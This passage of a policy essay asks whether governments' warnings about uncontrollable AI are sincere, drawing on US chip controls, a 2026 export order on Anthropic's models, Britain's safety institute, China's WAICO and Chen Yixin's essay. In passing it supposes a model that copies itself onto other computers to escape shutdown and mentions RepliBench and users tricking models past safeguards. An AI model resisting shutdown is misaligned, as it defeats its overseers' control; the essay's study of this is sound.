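American officials were also fairly open about wanting to stay ahead. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a fact sheet on the Diffusion rule, calls it essential that "the world's AI runs on American rails". It recommends the rule partly for "keeping frontier training at home". The main American law on export controls, passed in 2018, states that national security "requires that the United States maintain its leadership" in science and technology. Under that law, seeking an advantage already counts as a security reason, so officials don't need to use safety as cover for it.

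The Diffusion rule shows how a leading state can keep other countries behind it. Outside 18 close allies and partners, the rule limited how much computing power an approved company could build up in each country. The limit rose eightfold on a published schedule between the first quarter of 2025 and 2027. The Bureau of Industry and Security set each step about 12 months, "or one generation", behind the cluster of chips that it expected the most advanced models to need. American companies with the broadest approval had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States. China got no allowance under the schedule because the strict controls on it stayed in place.

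A foreign government could reasonably object that this would have deliberately kept much of the world a year behind. But it could hardly accuse Washington of hiding the plan, because the Bureau published the schedule and explained how it had chosen the numbers.

A sceptic would do better to compare the controls with officials' reassurances about them. Gina Raimondo, Biden's Commerce Secretary, said in November 2022 that the United States was "not seeking a decoupling from China". Janet Yellen, his Treasury Secretary, said in April 2023 that the controls were not designed to stifle China's economic and technological modernisation. Kot compares these statements with one analyst's judgement that the economic costs to China would be "well out of proportion" to the military and intelligence concerns Washington had cited. If American officials did understate a motive, it was probably economic rivalry,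 which they played down by talking about the Chinese army.

Kot offers a more innocent explanation of why the controls grew so broad. Since the 1990s the United States had tried to approve sales to civilian buyers in China and block sales that would directly strengthen the army, which depended on telling the two apart. As the Chinese state drew private companies and the defence industry closer together, American officials trusted the distinction less and moved from blocking particular buyers to restricting the whole country. Kot admits that a single case can't establish the theory. Triolo disputes the premise, saying that the companies building China's most advanced models are civilian and have little or no connection to the army. If he is right, the controls rest partly on a mistake, though American officials could have made it honestly.

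### Controls without alarm

Chip controls can weaken when a government stops sounding frightened of AI, as they did under the Trump administration. In February 2025, Vice President J. D. Vance told a summit in Paris that he had not come to talk about AI safety. "I'm here to talk about AI opportunity," he said, as quoted by Dodge and Hochberg. Trump had already revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office, ending its reporting requirements for companies that trained powerful models. In May, his Commerce Department dropped the Diffusion rule on chip exports, saying it would have stifled American innovation.

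Chip controls on China largely remained after the alarm faded. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that when the Bureau of Industry and Security abandoned the Diffusion rule, it also issued guidance against diverting American chips, a policy statement on using such chips to train AI models, and guidance on advanced chips from China. A month earlier, the administration had stopped sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China to comply with the earlier limits.

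The administration was not consistent. It let H20 sales resume that summer. In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell a stronger chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the revenue, though he excluded Nvidia's newest chips. A government that dreaded Chinese AI would be unlikely to sell China the chips to build it for a share of the revenue. Trump seems to treat chips as both a source of advantage and something to bargain with.

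Members of Congress also proposed chip controls for reasons that do not require believing that AI might escape human control. The Chip Security Act, introduced in 2025, would require advanced chips to have a way to check their location so that officials could detect smuggling. The GAIN AI Act, introduced the same year, would require chipmakers to offer their chips to American buyers before selling them to China.

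An American government therefore doesn't need to profess alarm about loss of control to keep chips from China. That makes it less likely that earlier officials feigned such alarm for this purpose, since they would have been making an argument they didn't need. This inference is limited, because keeping a restriction is easier than introducing one, and the officials of 2022 had to persuade companies and allies to accept something new. But even then, the reasons they published were military.

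### The letter to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026 the administration applied export controls to Anthropic, an American AI company. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, wrote that the company needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and threatened civil and criminal penalties. A briefing from the law firm Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), calls the step unprecedented and notes that the restriction covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic responded by withdrawing both models from everyone, including Americans.

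Press accounts of Lutnick's reasons differ. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, states that he did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Kim (2026), in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'*, cites a Reuters report that he pointed to the risk of exploitation by military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia.

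Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* suggests how both reports could be right. Lutnick cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, and a regulation on military-intelligence uses by certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. He didn't explain which of those uses the models made possible. One reporter could take the citation as a reason, while another could notice that he hadn't explained it.

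Neither account mentions loss of control, and the order doesn't fit that fear well. If Lutnick had thought that Mythos 5 might escape its owners, he would have had little reason to sort its users by nationality, since an American could cause the accident as easily as a Canadian. Sorting by nationality makes sense against spies and thieves. The rule he cited doesn't explain why he included Canadians, though he may have feared that access would leak through friendly countries. In the part of their article that Claude largely wrote, Dodge and Hochberg mention a supposed trigger, which was that researchers at Amazon had shown that users could trick the models into ignoring their safeguards. That would also be a worry about misuse.

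The department relaxed the order two weeks later. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes a letter of 26 June that let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to approved organisations without a licence. Lutnick had considered the "diversion risks" (that the model would reach the wrong people) and was satisfied with the safeguards. Anthropic had promised to work with the government on protocols, standards and the release of its models.

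The June order looks more like a hurried reaction to models with dangerous cyber skills than an attempt to win foreign support through fear. It would have been an incompetent attempt, since the government published neither the order nor the reason for it, as Just Security noted. Allies lost access along with rivals, and Axios reports that this hurt the allies' cyber capabilities. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau, told a House committee that no interagency review had taken place and that the law didn't require one, according to S&P Global (2026).

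### From governing AI to restricting China

Triolo nevertheless links fear of AI to the controls on China. He traces the controls partly to compute governance, the proposal to govern AI by governing the computing power needed to build it. He also traces them to enthusiasm in Washington for "choke points", technologies that a rival needs and can buy from only a few suppliers.

Compute governance came from people who worried about AI in general. Triolo credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom with some of the early thinking and says researchers concerned with AI alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend, first made the idea popular. In a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI, Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin, Jack Clark and others treated computing power as a key factor. Clark later co-founded Anthropic.

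Computing power appealed to them because it is unusually easy to control. Anyone can copy an algorithm, but training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, and few companies can make them. The Bureau reasoned the same way when it set the threshold for its control on model weights at 10²⁶ training operations, judging that nobody could train a model on that scale without advanced chips.

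According to Triolo, the people promoting the idea in 2021 and 2022 mostly discussed how to prevent anyone from misusing AI, but they soon turned to how to stop China from misusing it or from being the first to build a system as capable as a human across most tasks. He names the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre in Washington, as an early source of this focus. Its major funder was Open Philanthropy, a foundation with ties to the effective altruism movement, which takes catastrophic risks from AI very seriously. Several former officials of the centre then shaped the controls from inside the White House and the Commerce Department.

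People who warned about AI did help to write rules against China, which could support the Chinese charge, but Triolo doesn't accuse them of pretending. He allows that they may have been right to worry about terrorists, but calls their later concentration on China "misguided". He thinks it has made international rules on AI safety much harder to reach, because no set of rules can work without China. His best evidence against Amodei doesn't show pretence either. In 2017 Amodei warned that a race between the United States and China could "create the perfect storm for safety catastrophes", and by 2025 he wanted the United States to win that race, but he could have changed his mind about how to handle the danger while still believing in it.

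A sincere believer might restrict chips too, either to protect a lead that leaves time for caution or to have fewer organisations building dangerous systems. The chip controls therefore don't show whether the people behind them were afraid. The policies those people wanted for chips at home are better evidence.

### A test from trade law

Judges in trade disputes have faced a similar problem. Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) may block imports that could spread disease, so a government that wants to protect its own farmers or fishermen from competition has an incentive to claim such a risk. WTO rules therefore forbid a country from being arbitrarily stricter about one risk than about a comparable one when the difference amounts to discrimination or a disguised restriction on trade.

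The Australia Salmon case of 1998 shows how the rule works. Australia banned uncooked Canadian salmon, saying that it could bring fish diseases into the country. Canada complained, and the judges found that Australia admitted bait herring and live ornamental fish, which carried at least as high a risk. They also took into account that Australia had no comparably strict controls on moving salmon within the country, and that it hadn't based the ban on a proper risk assessment. They concluded that the ban was a disguised restriction on trade, without having to find out what Australian officials privately believed.

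A reader can also check whether a leading state restrains its own laboratories for the reason it gives for restraining foreign ones. Whether it does depends on which reason it gives.

A government can consistently keep arms from an enemy while buying them itself, because the enemy's weapons threaten its people in a way that its own do not. The United States therefore has little inconsistency to explain if it keeps AI from China because the Chinese army would use it.

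Theft by terrorists is a harder case. The Bureau of Industry and Security warned that a terrorist organisation that obtained an advanced model's weights might have the model's full abilities permanently, and it set security conditions for storing such weights abroad. Weights stolen from a data centre in California could do the same damage. But an export agency has little power over a computer that stays in California, so the fair comparison is with the government as a whole. Biden's executive order required companies to report how they protected their weights but didn't require them to meet any particular standard. This was a much lighter burden than a licence, though it addressed the same danger. The gap between the foreign and domestic rules widened after Trump revoked the order.

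Loss of control would be the most embarrassing reason for a leading state to give for restricting its rivals, because the danger arises first in the most advanced laboratories, which are its own. If a government said it was withholding chips from China for fear of runaway AI, while its leading politicians said that American companies could regulate themselves, its fear would be very hard to believe. But the United States has mostly given other reasons for its chip controls. Its leniency at home suggests that the people now in charge aren't very afraid of losing control of AI, rather than that they are feigning fear.

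Amodei comes much closer to giving that reason, and he does better on the test than Global Times allows, because his call to slow down included his own company. He made that restraint conditional on keeping the lead, and Ma may be right that nobody will slow down. Still, a company head who only wanted to hamper China could have asked for the chip controls without calling for his own company to slow down.

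A government whose fear is sincere can also fail the test. It can inspect laboratories on its own soil and sue or arrest their owners, but it can do none of this in a rival's country, so it may have good reason to restrict foreigners earlier and more severely. Or its ministries may not have coordinated their rules. The salmon judges also had scientists to tell them which fish carried which diseases, whereas nobody can yet say with much confidence how the risk of losing control compares between American and Chinese laboratories. A large difference in treatment is therefore a reason to ask the government for an explanation, and the quality of that explanation helps show whether the fear is sincere.

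## What standing abroad can a government gain by warning of uncontrollable AI?

A government that warns about uncontrollable AI can gain standing abroad even if no rival slows down and no one loses access to chips. Other governments may come to its meetings, work from its drafts and treat it as a power they have to consult. This matters most to a country that can't win the same respect by building the best models.

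The government that calls a meeting decides whom to invite and what to discuss, and its officials usually write the first draft of whatever the guests sign. If the meeting leads to a permanent body, the host has a good claim to the headquarters. A grave danger makes the invitation hard to refuse, because a minister who skips a meeting on the survival of humanity looks careless.

A state without frontier laboratories loses little by warning of uncontrollable AI, because it has no companies of its own to restrain. Malta was in a similar position in 1967, when Arvid Pardo, its ambassador to the United Nations, warned the General Assembly that technologically advanced countries could seize the deep seabed and put weapons on it. Malta could not mine the deep sea, so it lost nothing by proposing that the seabed belong to all mankind. Pardo may well have been sincere, but his speech also raised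 Malta's standing. It helped to start the negotiations that produced the 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea, and it won a country that had been independent for only three years a place in the history of international law.

A government that warned only to gain standing would put its effort into visible events, such as summits and signing ceremonies, and lose interest once it had that standing. It would neglect work that is slow, obscure or unpopular with its own companies. A frightened government would hold summits too, since no country can deal with the danger alone, so what a government does after a summit is better evidence of whether its fear is real than the summit itself.

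### Britain's summit

Britain had reason to want standing abroad in 2023, because it had recently left the European Union and American companies led the field in AI. Even Google DeepMind, which is based in London, has an American parent company. That June the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, openly sought status for Britain when he said he wanted to make it "not just the intellectual home, but the geographical home" of global AI safety regulation.

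The official aims of the Bletchley summit were more modest. In September 2023 the government published five objectives: to reach a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI, agree on a process for working together, discuss what companies should do, find topics for joint research, and show how safe development would let people use AI for good around the world. Its introduction to the summit named two kinds of risk to discuss, misuse and loss of control. Neither the objectives nor the introduction mentions British prestige, but governments rarely list prestige as an official aim.

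Sunak did not exaggerate the danger to attract people to his summit. A week before it, he said that in the most unlikely and extreme cases humanity could lose control of AI completely. He then said that people need not lose sleep over this and that he didn't want to be alarmist. A host inflating the fear would probably have left out those reassurances.

The summit gave Britain the standing it wanted. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, as did the European Union, and South Korea and France agreed to host the next meetings. If Britain had cared only about standing, its effort should have fallen off afterwards.

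### Britain after the summit

Britain kept funding this work after the summit. It had already given £100 million to a taskforce on frontier AI, which it turned into the AI Safety Institute. The institute later reported a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. That budget is a small sacrifice, roughly one pound in every 20,000 that the British government spends, but it is much more than the roughly $10 million the American institute began with. Labour kept the institute going after winning the election of July 2024, although Sunak, a Conservative, had the credit for founding it.

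This is evidence against a pure search for status, but it is weaker than it seems, because the institute itself raised Britain's standing. Other countries copied it, and American companies let it test models before release. The subjects it chose to study are stronger evidence. In April 2025 its researchers published RepliBench, which tests for the skills a model would need to copy itself onto other computers without permission. Few foreign ministers will ever hear of RepliBench, so it is unlikely to win Britain much status. A few months later the institute helped launch a £15 million fund for AI alignment research.

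The renaming to AI Security Institute in February 2025 fits the status motive better. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced it at the Munich Security Conference, three days after the end of the Paris AI summit, where Vance said he had not come to talk about AI safety. Kyle said the institute would leave aside bias and free speech and concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime. Britain had also joined the United States in declining to sign the summit's declaration. A government that wanted to stay in favour with Washington would have done all of this. But RepliBench came out two months after the renaming. If Britain had taken up loss of control only to impress other governments, it would have had good reason to drop the research once the most important of them lost interest.

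Britain's record is weakest on legislation. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, but the government's AI update of 7 September 2026 still lists no frontier AI bill. A government seeking status would behave this way, since a law would keep annoying the companies and the US government long after the praise had ended. There are other explanations. Sunak had asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they didn't yet understand, and Britain has little power over laboratories in California. A law can also bring standing, as the European Union's AI Act did, so a government that wanted only to be seen leading might have hurried to pass one.

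Britain's motives look mixed. Its leaders wanted the country to be the home of AI safety, and they were worried enough to pay for years of technical work, but apparently not enough to confront AI companies.

### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China would give up more than Britain by urging restraint, because it has laboratories close behind the leaders. The organisation it has founded does not call for restraint. Premier Li Qiang proposed it on 26 July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). He did touch on loss of control, saying, "No matter how technology evolves, it should be under human control," according to Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025*.

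A year later, on 16 July 2026, 29 countries including China signed the agreement establishing the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), headquartered in Shanghai, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records eight more signatories on 30 and 31 July. By November the ministry counted 38 founding members, according to Mchunu's newsletter *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The list in SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) includes Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa. The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* notes that no member of the G7 or the European Union signed at the launch.

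Very little of the charter concerns loss of control. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, summarises the four purposes in Article 2. The first three are to develop human-centred AI that is available to all, to expand cooperation in a fair and non-discriminatory environment, and to narrow the gap in access between countries. Only the fourth deals with danger. Under it, members will address AI's "risks, challenges and impacts" together and promote safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy AI. Magliveras's summary doesn't mention loss of control, though it could come under this fourth purpose, along with deepfakes and lost jobs.

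The functions in Article 3 are more practical and have even less to do with uncontrollable AI. They include matching supply with demand among the members, building up their AI skills, aligning their technical standards and encouraging open-source development. A post on the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog builds on China's 2025 proposal to describe a more ambitious, hypothetical organisation, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, with authority to harmonise safety standards and monitor compliance. The actual organisation has a council and a secretariat, but Magliveras describes no power of inspection.

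The members' requests fit the charter. At the launch, Cambodia's prime minister asked for broader access to advanced models and computing power, and Kazakhstan was proposed as the site of a Central Asian office, according to Caixin Global (2026). *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*, in the Tehran Times, reports that an Iranian official called for affordable access to computing power and models at the organisation's first summit, in Beijing. The dangers Iran raised were the military use of AI and ethical problems.

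### A bid to write the rules, or a public service

Critics think China wants to write the rules for AI. Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, a group that campaigns for free expression, argues in CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026) that WAICO can help China do this without replacing any existing body. He says it can bring governments together, train officials and set technical standards until China's approach, which puts state control above individual rights, seems normal. Members can then promote that approach in older and more influential forums. Arindrajit Basu of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in India's World's *China’s WAICO and the Contest to Shape the Global AI Order*, similarly thinks Beijing hopes to win support in developing countries for a "state-centric" vision of technology.

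Veronika Blablová, a researcher at the Bratislava think tank CEIAS, doubts that WAICO is mainly about rules. It seems to her mostly to group under one organisation what China was already doing with individual countries. She expects it to give China more partners, a dependable group of supporters at the United Nations and new outlets for Chinese AI. Chinese standards might then spread with the models and data centres, without anyone having to negotiate them.

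Defenders of the World AI Cooperation Organisation (WAICO) describe it as a public service. Xi called it an answer to the call of the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, told the same conference that a handful of countries or companies could not be left to govern AI: "Every nation needs a seat at the table." A Chinese research institute's analysis, summarised in PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai*, contrasts WAICO's openness with American export controls. Even this favourable analysis describes WAICO's joint work on risk as detecting deepfakes and responding to cross-border AI attacks.

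The defenders are right that most developing countries lack the chips, data and trained people to build advanced models, as India's World acknowledges. China's offer is small compared with that need. Xi promised 5,000 training places over five years, or a thousand a year for the whole developing world. The critics could still be right even if the service is useful, because a host gains more influence by providing something its guests want.

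China's formal power in WAICO is limited. Decisions need consensus or, if all efforts at consensus fail, two-thirds of the members present and voting. Two-thirds of all members must attend. With 38 members, a quorum would be 26, and if all 26 voted, 18 could pass a decision against China's wishes. China's influence would have to come from hosting the secretariat and helping to pay for it. The charter allows contributions from governments, companies and individuals as well as members' dues.

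Almost none of this depends on fear. Critics and defenders disagree about whose interests WAICO serves, but both say it attracts members with technology and training. Xu Ying, a commentator for the state broadcaster CGTN who supports the project, openly called WAICO "a geopolitical signal" in *China's WAICO proposal and the reordering of global AI governance* (2025). Although WAICO is good evidence that China wants standing, it is poor evidence that China feigns fear to get it, because the founding agreement would have been an obvious place to use that fear.

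It is too early to know whether China's effort will fall off now that Shanghai has the headquarters. China's legislature has ratified the agreement, according to Mchunu, and its ambassador in Washington has invited the United States to join, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization*. Both steps were easy. The agreement takes effect after only three ratifications, so the organisation could formally exist long before it does any substantial work, and a government seeking status would be content with that. If China's main purpose were to prevent loss of control, it would press the council to set up a working group on the most dangerous models and pay engineers to staff it.

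### Choosing which danger to talk about

Blablová notes that WAICO treats AI safety largely as a matter of sharing capabilities with states that lack them. That definition suits China well, because it counts a country that gives away capable models as making the world safer.

Dong Ting, an associate professor at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, thinks all the major powers stress the AI dangers that suit them. In *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, Dong (2025) asks why governments keep agreeing that AI threatens everyone and then go back to competing. Scientists can measure the effects of nuclear weapons, such as blast and radiation, but nobody can prove to everyone's satisfaction whether AI's greatest risk is unemployment, discrimination or a takeover by machines, so each power is free to choose which danger to stress.

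In Dong's account, the United States talks about existential risks from frontier models, which presents its companies as both the source of the danger and essential partners in controlling it. Europe talks about ethics and trustworthy AI, which extends its experience of regulating data. China calls AI safety a global public good, which challenges Western dominance. Dong argues that "we construct risk narratives first, then deduce technical threats", which reverses the proper order. Dong doesn't conclude that the threats are unreal, and still wants solid research and practical safeguards.

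Dong is probably right that governments choose their emphasis to suit themselves, but the claim about order goes too far. Alan Turing said in 1951 that people should expect machines to take control at some stage, some seventy years before governments took up the idea. A convenient emphasis can also have an innocent cause, because officials learn about AI from the experts and companies closest to them. American officials would hear more about frontier models than European officials would, even if nobody in Washington were thinking about advantage.

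The American example was also out of date by the time Dong's commentary appeared in September 2025, because the Trump administration no longer stressed the danger. The United States was still ahead, so its lead can't explain the change, and domestic politics is a better explanation.

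## What can a government gain at home by warning of uncontrollable AI?

Most government warnings reach citizens, officials and companies at home before they reach anyone abroad. A government can gain from alarming these people even if no rival slows down and no foreign minister attends its summit.

A warning can reassure a public that is already worried about AI. If the government stays silent, it looks careless or too friendly with the AI companies. A minister who names the danger and announces a plan looks in charge. This works best when the alarm is moderate and the government can visibly do something about the danger. A minister who said that nobody could stop the machines would only frighten people.

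An agency can also gain money and authority by warning of a danger it exists to fight. Its officials needn't lie to do this. People who think a danger is serious are more likely to choose a career fighting it, and years of studying little else may make it seem more serious.

A government can gain powers that citizens would otherwise refuse it, and this is the gain that should worry them most. Suppose a government wants to inspect every large data centre and read the records of everyone who uses one. Companies and civil liberties groups would object, but objecting would be harder if the government said that an escaped AI system could be running undetected on any of those machines. The inspections might help to find such a system, but they would also help the police to find dissidents.

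### Calling a danger existential

In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), the political scientists Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde call the process behind this last gain securitisation. A speaker, usually a leader or an official, declares that something valuable faces a threat to its existence, argues that normal politics is too slow, and asks for exceptional measures such as secrecy, emergency spending or limits on rights. Securitisation succeeds only if the audience agrees, which lets the speaker break rules that would otherwise bind the government.

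Buzan and his colleagues deliberately didn't ask whether the threat was real, so their theory can't show whether a government is sincere. But it suggests what to look for in a warning: what the speaker says is in danger, which measures they want, and whose agreement they need. Uncontrollable AI fits the theory unusually well, since the thing in danger could be the whole human race.

The audience for such a warning differs between countries. An American president may need to persuade Congress, the courts and eventually the voters. A Chinese minister mainly needs to persuade the Communist Party's leaders and the ministries and companies that would carry out his measures. The Party still has to respond to public worries to keep its authority, as Samm Sacks, who studies Chinese technology policy at the think tank New America, points out in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. After Baidu put driverless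 taxis on the streets of Wuhan, protests by taxi drivers caught the leadership's attention. Chinese courts have also ruled for people who sued after losing their jobs to AI. A government that wanted to reassure these people would talk about jobs and would gain little from warning of runaway machines.

### The missile gap and the Iraq war

The American "missile gap" shows how an exaggerated danger can spread without any one person inventing it. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, American politicians and journalists warned that the Soviets would soon have far more long-range nuclear missiles than the United States. In August 1958, American intelligence estimated that they could have 500 by 1961 or 1962. John F. Kennedy used the gap against the Republicans in the 1960 presidential election. In September 1961, American analysts used satellite photographs to cut their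 estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The true number was about four, and the United States was well ahead.

In June 1961, Air Force intelligence still estimated that the Soviet Union had about 120 long-range missiles, while the Army and Navy thought it had only a few. If the missile gap was real, the Air Force would receive most of the new American missiles and the other services would lose money to it, so each service's estimate suited its budget. That doesn't prove that anyone lied, because the evidence was thin and each service could honestly read it in its own favor. While president, Eisenhower had grounds to doubt the gap, but he couldn't explain them fully without revealing secret flights over Soviet territory.

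In *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas* (2004), Chaim Kaufmann studied a more deliberate campaign, the Bush administration's case for invading Iraq. He looked for claims beyond what disinterested experts thought plausible, worst-case claims on many unrelated questions at once, double standards in judging intelligence, and circular reasoning. The administration said, for example, that Iraq had tried to buy aluminium tubes for enriching uranium, but specialists at the US Energy Department thought the tubes were for ordinary rockets. After the invasion, inspectors found no active nuclear weapons programme.

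Kaufmann argued that public debate failed to correct the claims partly because the White House controlled which intelligence the public saw, presidents enjoy deference in foreign policy, and the press didn't push back hard enough. A government would have some of the same advantages if it warned about AI on the basis of secret tests.

Kaufmann's comparison with disinterested experts is less useful for loss of control than it was for Iraq, because AI researchers disagree about the danger and many of them work for companies with an interest in the answer. Satellites eventually revealed how many missiles the Soviets had, but there is no agreed way to measure how close an AI system is to escaping control, so an exaggerated warning could go uncorrected much longer. The other marks still apply. If a ministry believed every alarming test result and dismissed every comforting one, outsiders would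 have good reason to suspect it.

### Lying abroad and lying at home

John Mearsheimer's *Why Leaders Lie* (2011) gives a reason to be more suspicious of warnings a government makes to its own citizens than of those it makes to rivals. Mearsheimer, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, expected to find many cases of leaders lying to each other but found few. Leaders seemed more willing to lie to their own people. He argues that governments don't trust one another on important matters, so lies to rivals seldom work, while citizens tend to believe their leaders about foreign dangers.

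Mearsheimer calls one kind of domestic lie fearmongering. A leader sees a threat, thinks the public doesn't take it seriously enough, and deceives people for what the leader considers their own good. In 1941, for instance, President Roosevelt, whose fear of Germany was real, misdescribed a clash between the American destroyer Greer and a German submarine to build support for confronting Germany. Mearsheimer thinks democracies are more prone to this than autocracies because democratic leaders depend more on public opinion.

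If he is right, a government is more likely to lie in a warning about uncontrollable AI meant mainly for its citizens than in one meant for a rival. But the lie would more often exaggerate a real worry than invent one. A foreign government that heard the domestic warning could reasonably believe that the worry was real and still doubt the numbers.

Mearsheimer's evidence supports this only loosely, because he drew on historical cases rather than a complete count, and a successful lie between governments may never come to light. Warnings also rarely reach only one audience now, since a translator can post a minister's article in English the day it appears. David Cowhig did this with much of his translation of an essay by China's state security minister.

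### The security minister's six risks

That minister, Chen Yixin, published the essay on 13 September 2026 in a magazine run by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. His ministry spies abroad and polices political threats at home. Infobae's *El máximo jefe de espionaje de China advierte de los peligros* (2026), a Spanish version of a New York Times report, says the ministry had spoken about AI's dangers before, but never in such detail. Chen was entering a public discussion of AI safety that the internet regulator usually leads, as Antena 3's *„Amenință direct securitatea noastră”. Agenția de spionaj a Chinei avertizează despre riscurile* notes.

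Chen listed six risks. The Chinese text of the list gives them in this order:

| Risk | Where the harm comes from, in Chen's account |
|---|---|
| Political security | Hostile forces that spread rumours with deepfakes and automated accounts |
| Cyberattacks | States and groups that use AI to find and exploit software flaws |
| Espionage and leaks | Foreign spies, insecure AI agents, and Chinese users who put sensitive data into foreign AI products |
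| Unbalanced development | Countries that restrict technology in the name of national security |
| Governance of society | Opaque or biased algorithms, misuse of personal data, and laws that lag behind |
| Warfare | Armed forces that gain an advantage from better algorithms |

None of these is AI escaping human control. Chen comes closest in the fifth, where he mentions opaque algorithms and automatic decisions that make it hard to hold anyone responsible. In the fourth, he complains that other countries make powerful AI too hard to get, which is the opposite of warning about it.

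*Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) treats the essay as the clearest evidence that China is arguing about something different from the United States. Channing Lee, who works at the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, writes that Americans weigh safety against speed and worry about what a model might do, while China's leaders weigh control against speed and are most immediately concerned with whether the spread of AI will weaken the Party's command of information, data and social order. She also credits Chen with warning that a fake video of a senior leader could set off unrest, but that example isn't in his list, and Infobae attributes a very similar one to Chan.

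Chen's requests fit the theory that agencies gain from alarm. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that he wanted stronger security reviews, closer coordination between departments, new laws on AI, and a supervision platform to monitor risks and warn of them early. Running the platform, even jointly, would give his ministry authority over an industry that other agencies now mostly oversee. According to Lianhe Zaobao, he also called for upholding the Party's overall leadership, which nobody in the Chinese government could easily oppose.

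Chen had some reason for alarm about cyberattacks. Chan reports that an American security company had recently used AI to build an experimental tool that could rapidly take over accounts on WeChat, a messaging service with 1.4 billion monthly users. Chen's political claims are harder to check. The only statistics in his list are that more than 500 million Chinese people use AI products and that daily use has passed 140 trillion tokens. These measure how much people use AI, not how much damage hostile forces have done with it. He may have inflated that danger, though his ministry could have evidence it keeps secret.

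Chen wanted more research on chips and software, according to China Daily, and did not ask Chinese companies to slow down. That would have pleased the agencies on the other side of Lee's division, the National Development and Reform Commission and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which promote the use of AI. The government's targets are more than 70 per cent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. A minister would challenge those targets by telling the Party that advanced AI might be uncontrollable, but not by blaming foreign enemies for the danger.

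Chen's essay came out a day after Amodei called for AI companies to slow down, but the timing proves little. Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026), a Bloomberg report, found no sign of coordination, and Chen didn't mention Amodei's proposal. Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore, told the New York Times that the essay set limits before talks with Washington by making clear that China wouldn't trade political security for an international safety agreement. Chen could have had that purpose as well as a domestic one.

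### Human control or Party control

Xi has talked about control more broadly than Chen did. During his visit to Washington in September 2026, he said that AI must stay under "human control". Lee asks whose control that would be.

The Chinese word for "controllable" has long been common in AI policy. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German research institute, explains in DigiChina's *Forum* that officials use it to refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for Chinese technology. She thinks that when Xi spoke of "loss of control" in July, he probably meant AI systems misbehaving instead. It was his first known mention of that risk for AI in particular, though he had raised it for future technologies in general at a Politburo study session in January. He also distinguished "inherent" risks from "secondary" ones, which could mean that he worries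 about flaws in the models themselves.

Arcesati does not conclude that Xi shares the fears of Western safety researchers. The day before his July speech, the Party's main theory journal published an essay that seemed to her to favour a wider idea of human control, which includes preserving people's judgement and power. Someone could lose that kind of control by relying on an obedient machine for every decision.

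Two imaginary models show how far control by people and control by the Party can differ. The first always obeys its owner, a dissident who uses it to organise protests, so a human controls it but the Party doesn't. The second refuses every question about Tiananmen Square but has learned to copy itself onto other computers when engineers try to shut it down. It would pass a political test, though nobody would really control it. A government that cared only about its own power might therefore worry about the first model and overlook the second.

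Concern for the Party doesn't prove that the wider concern is feigned, however. The Party can't control a system that no human can control, so even officials who cared only about staying in power would have a sincere reason to fear such a system if they thought it was possible and near. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that Chinese authorities take the possibility seriously enough to plan for it.

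Chinese officials have less reason to dwell on uncontrollable AI in public. The Party's claim to rule rests partly on its ability to keep order, and many people in China trust it to stop a rogue AI. An official who told citizens that it might not manage this would be admitting that the Party could fail. Officials gain most at home by warning about hostile foreigners, political rumours and leaked data, which they can use to justify more of the control that the Party already exercises. They gain little by warning that AI might escape that control, so domestic advantage is a poor explanation when a Chinese leader does so, especially to other officials.

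### What American politicians gain

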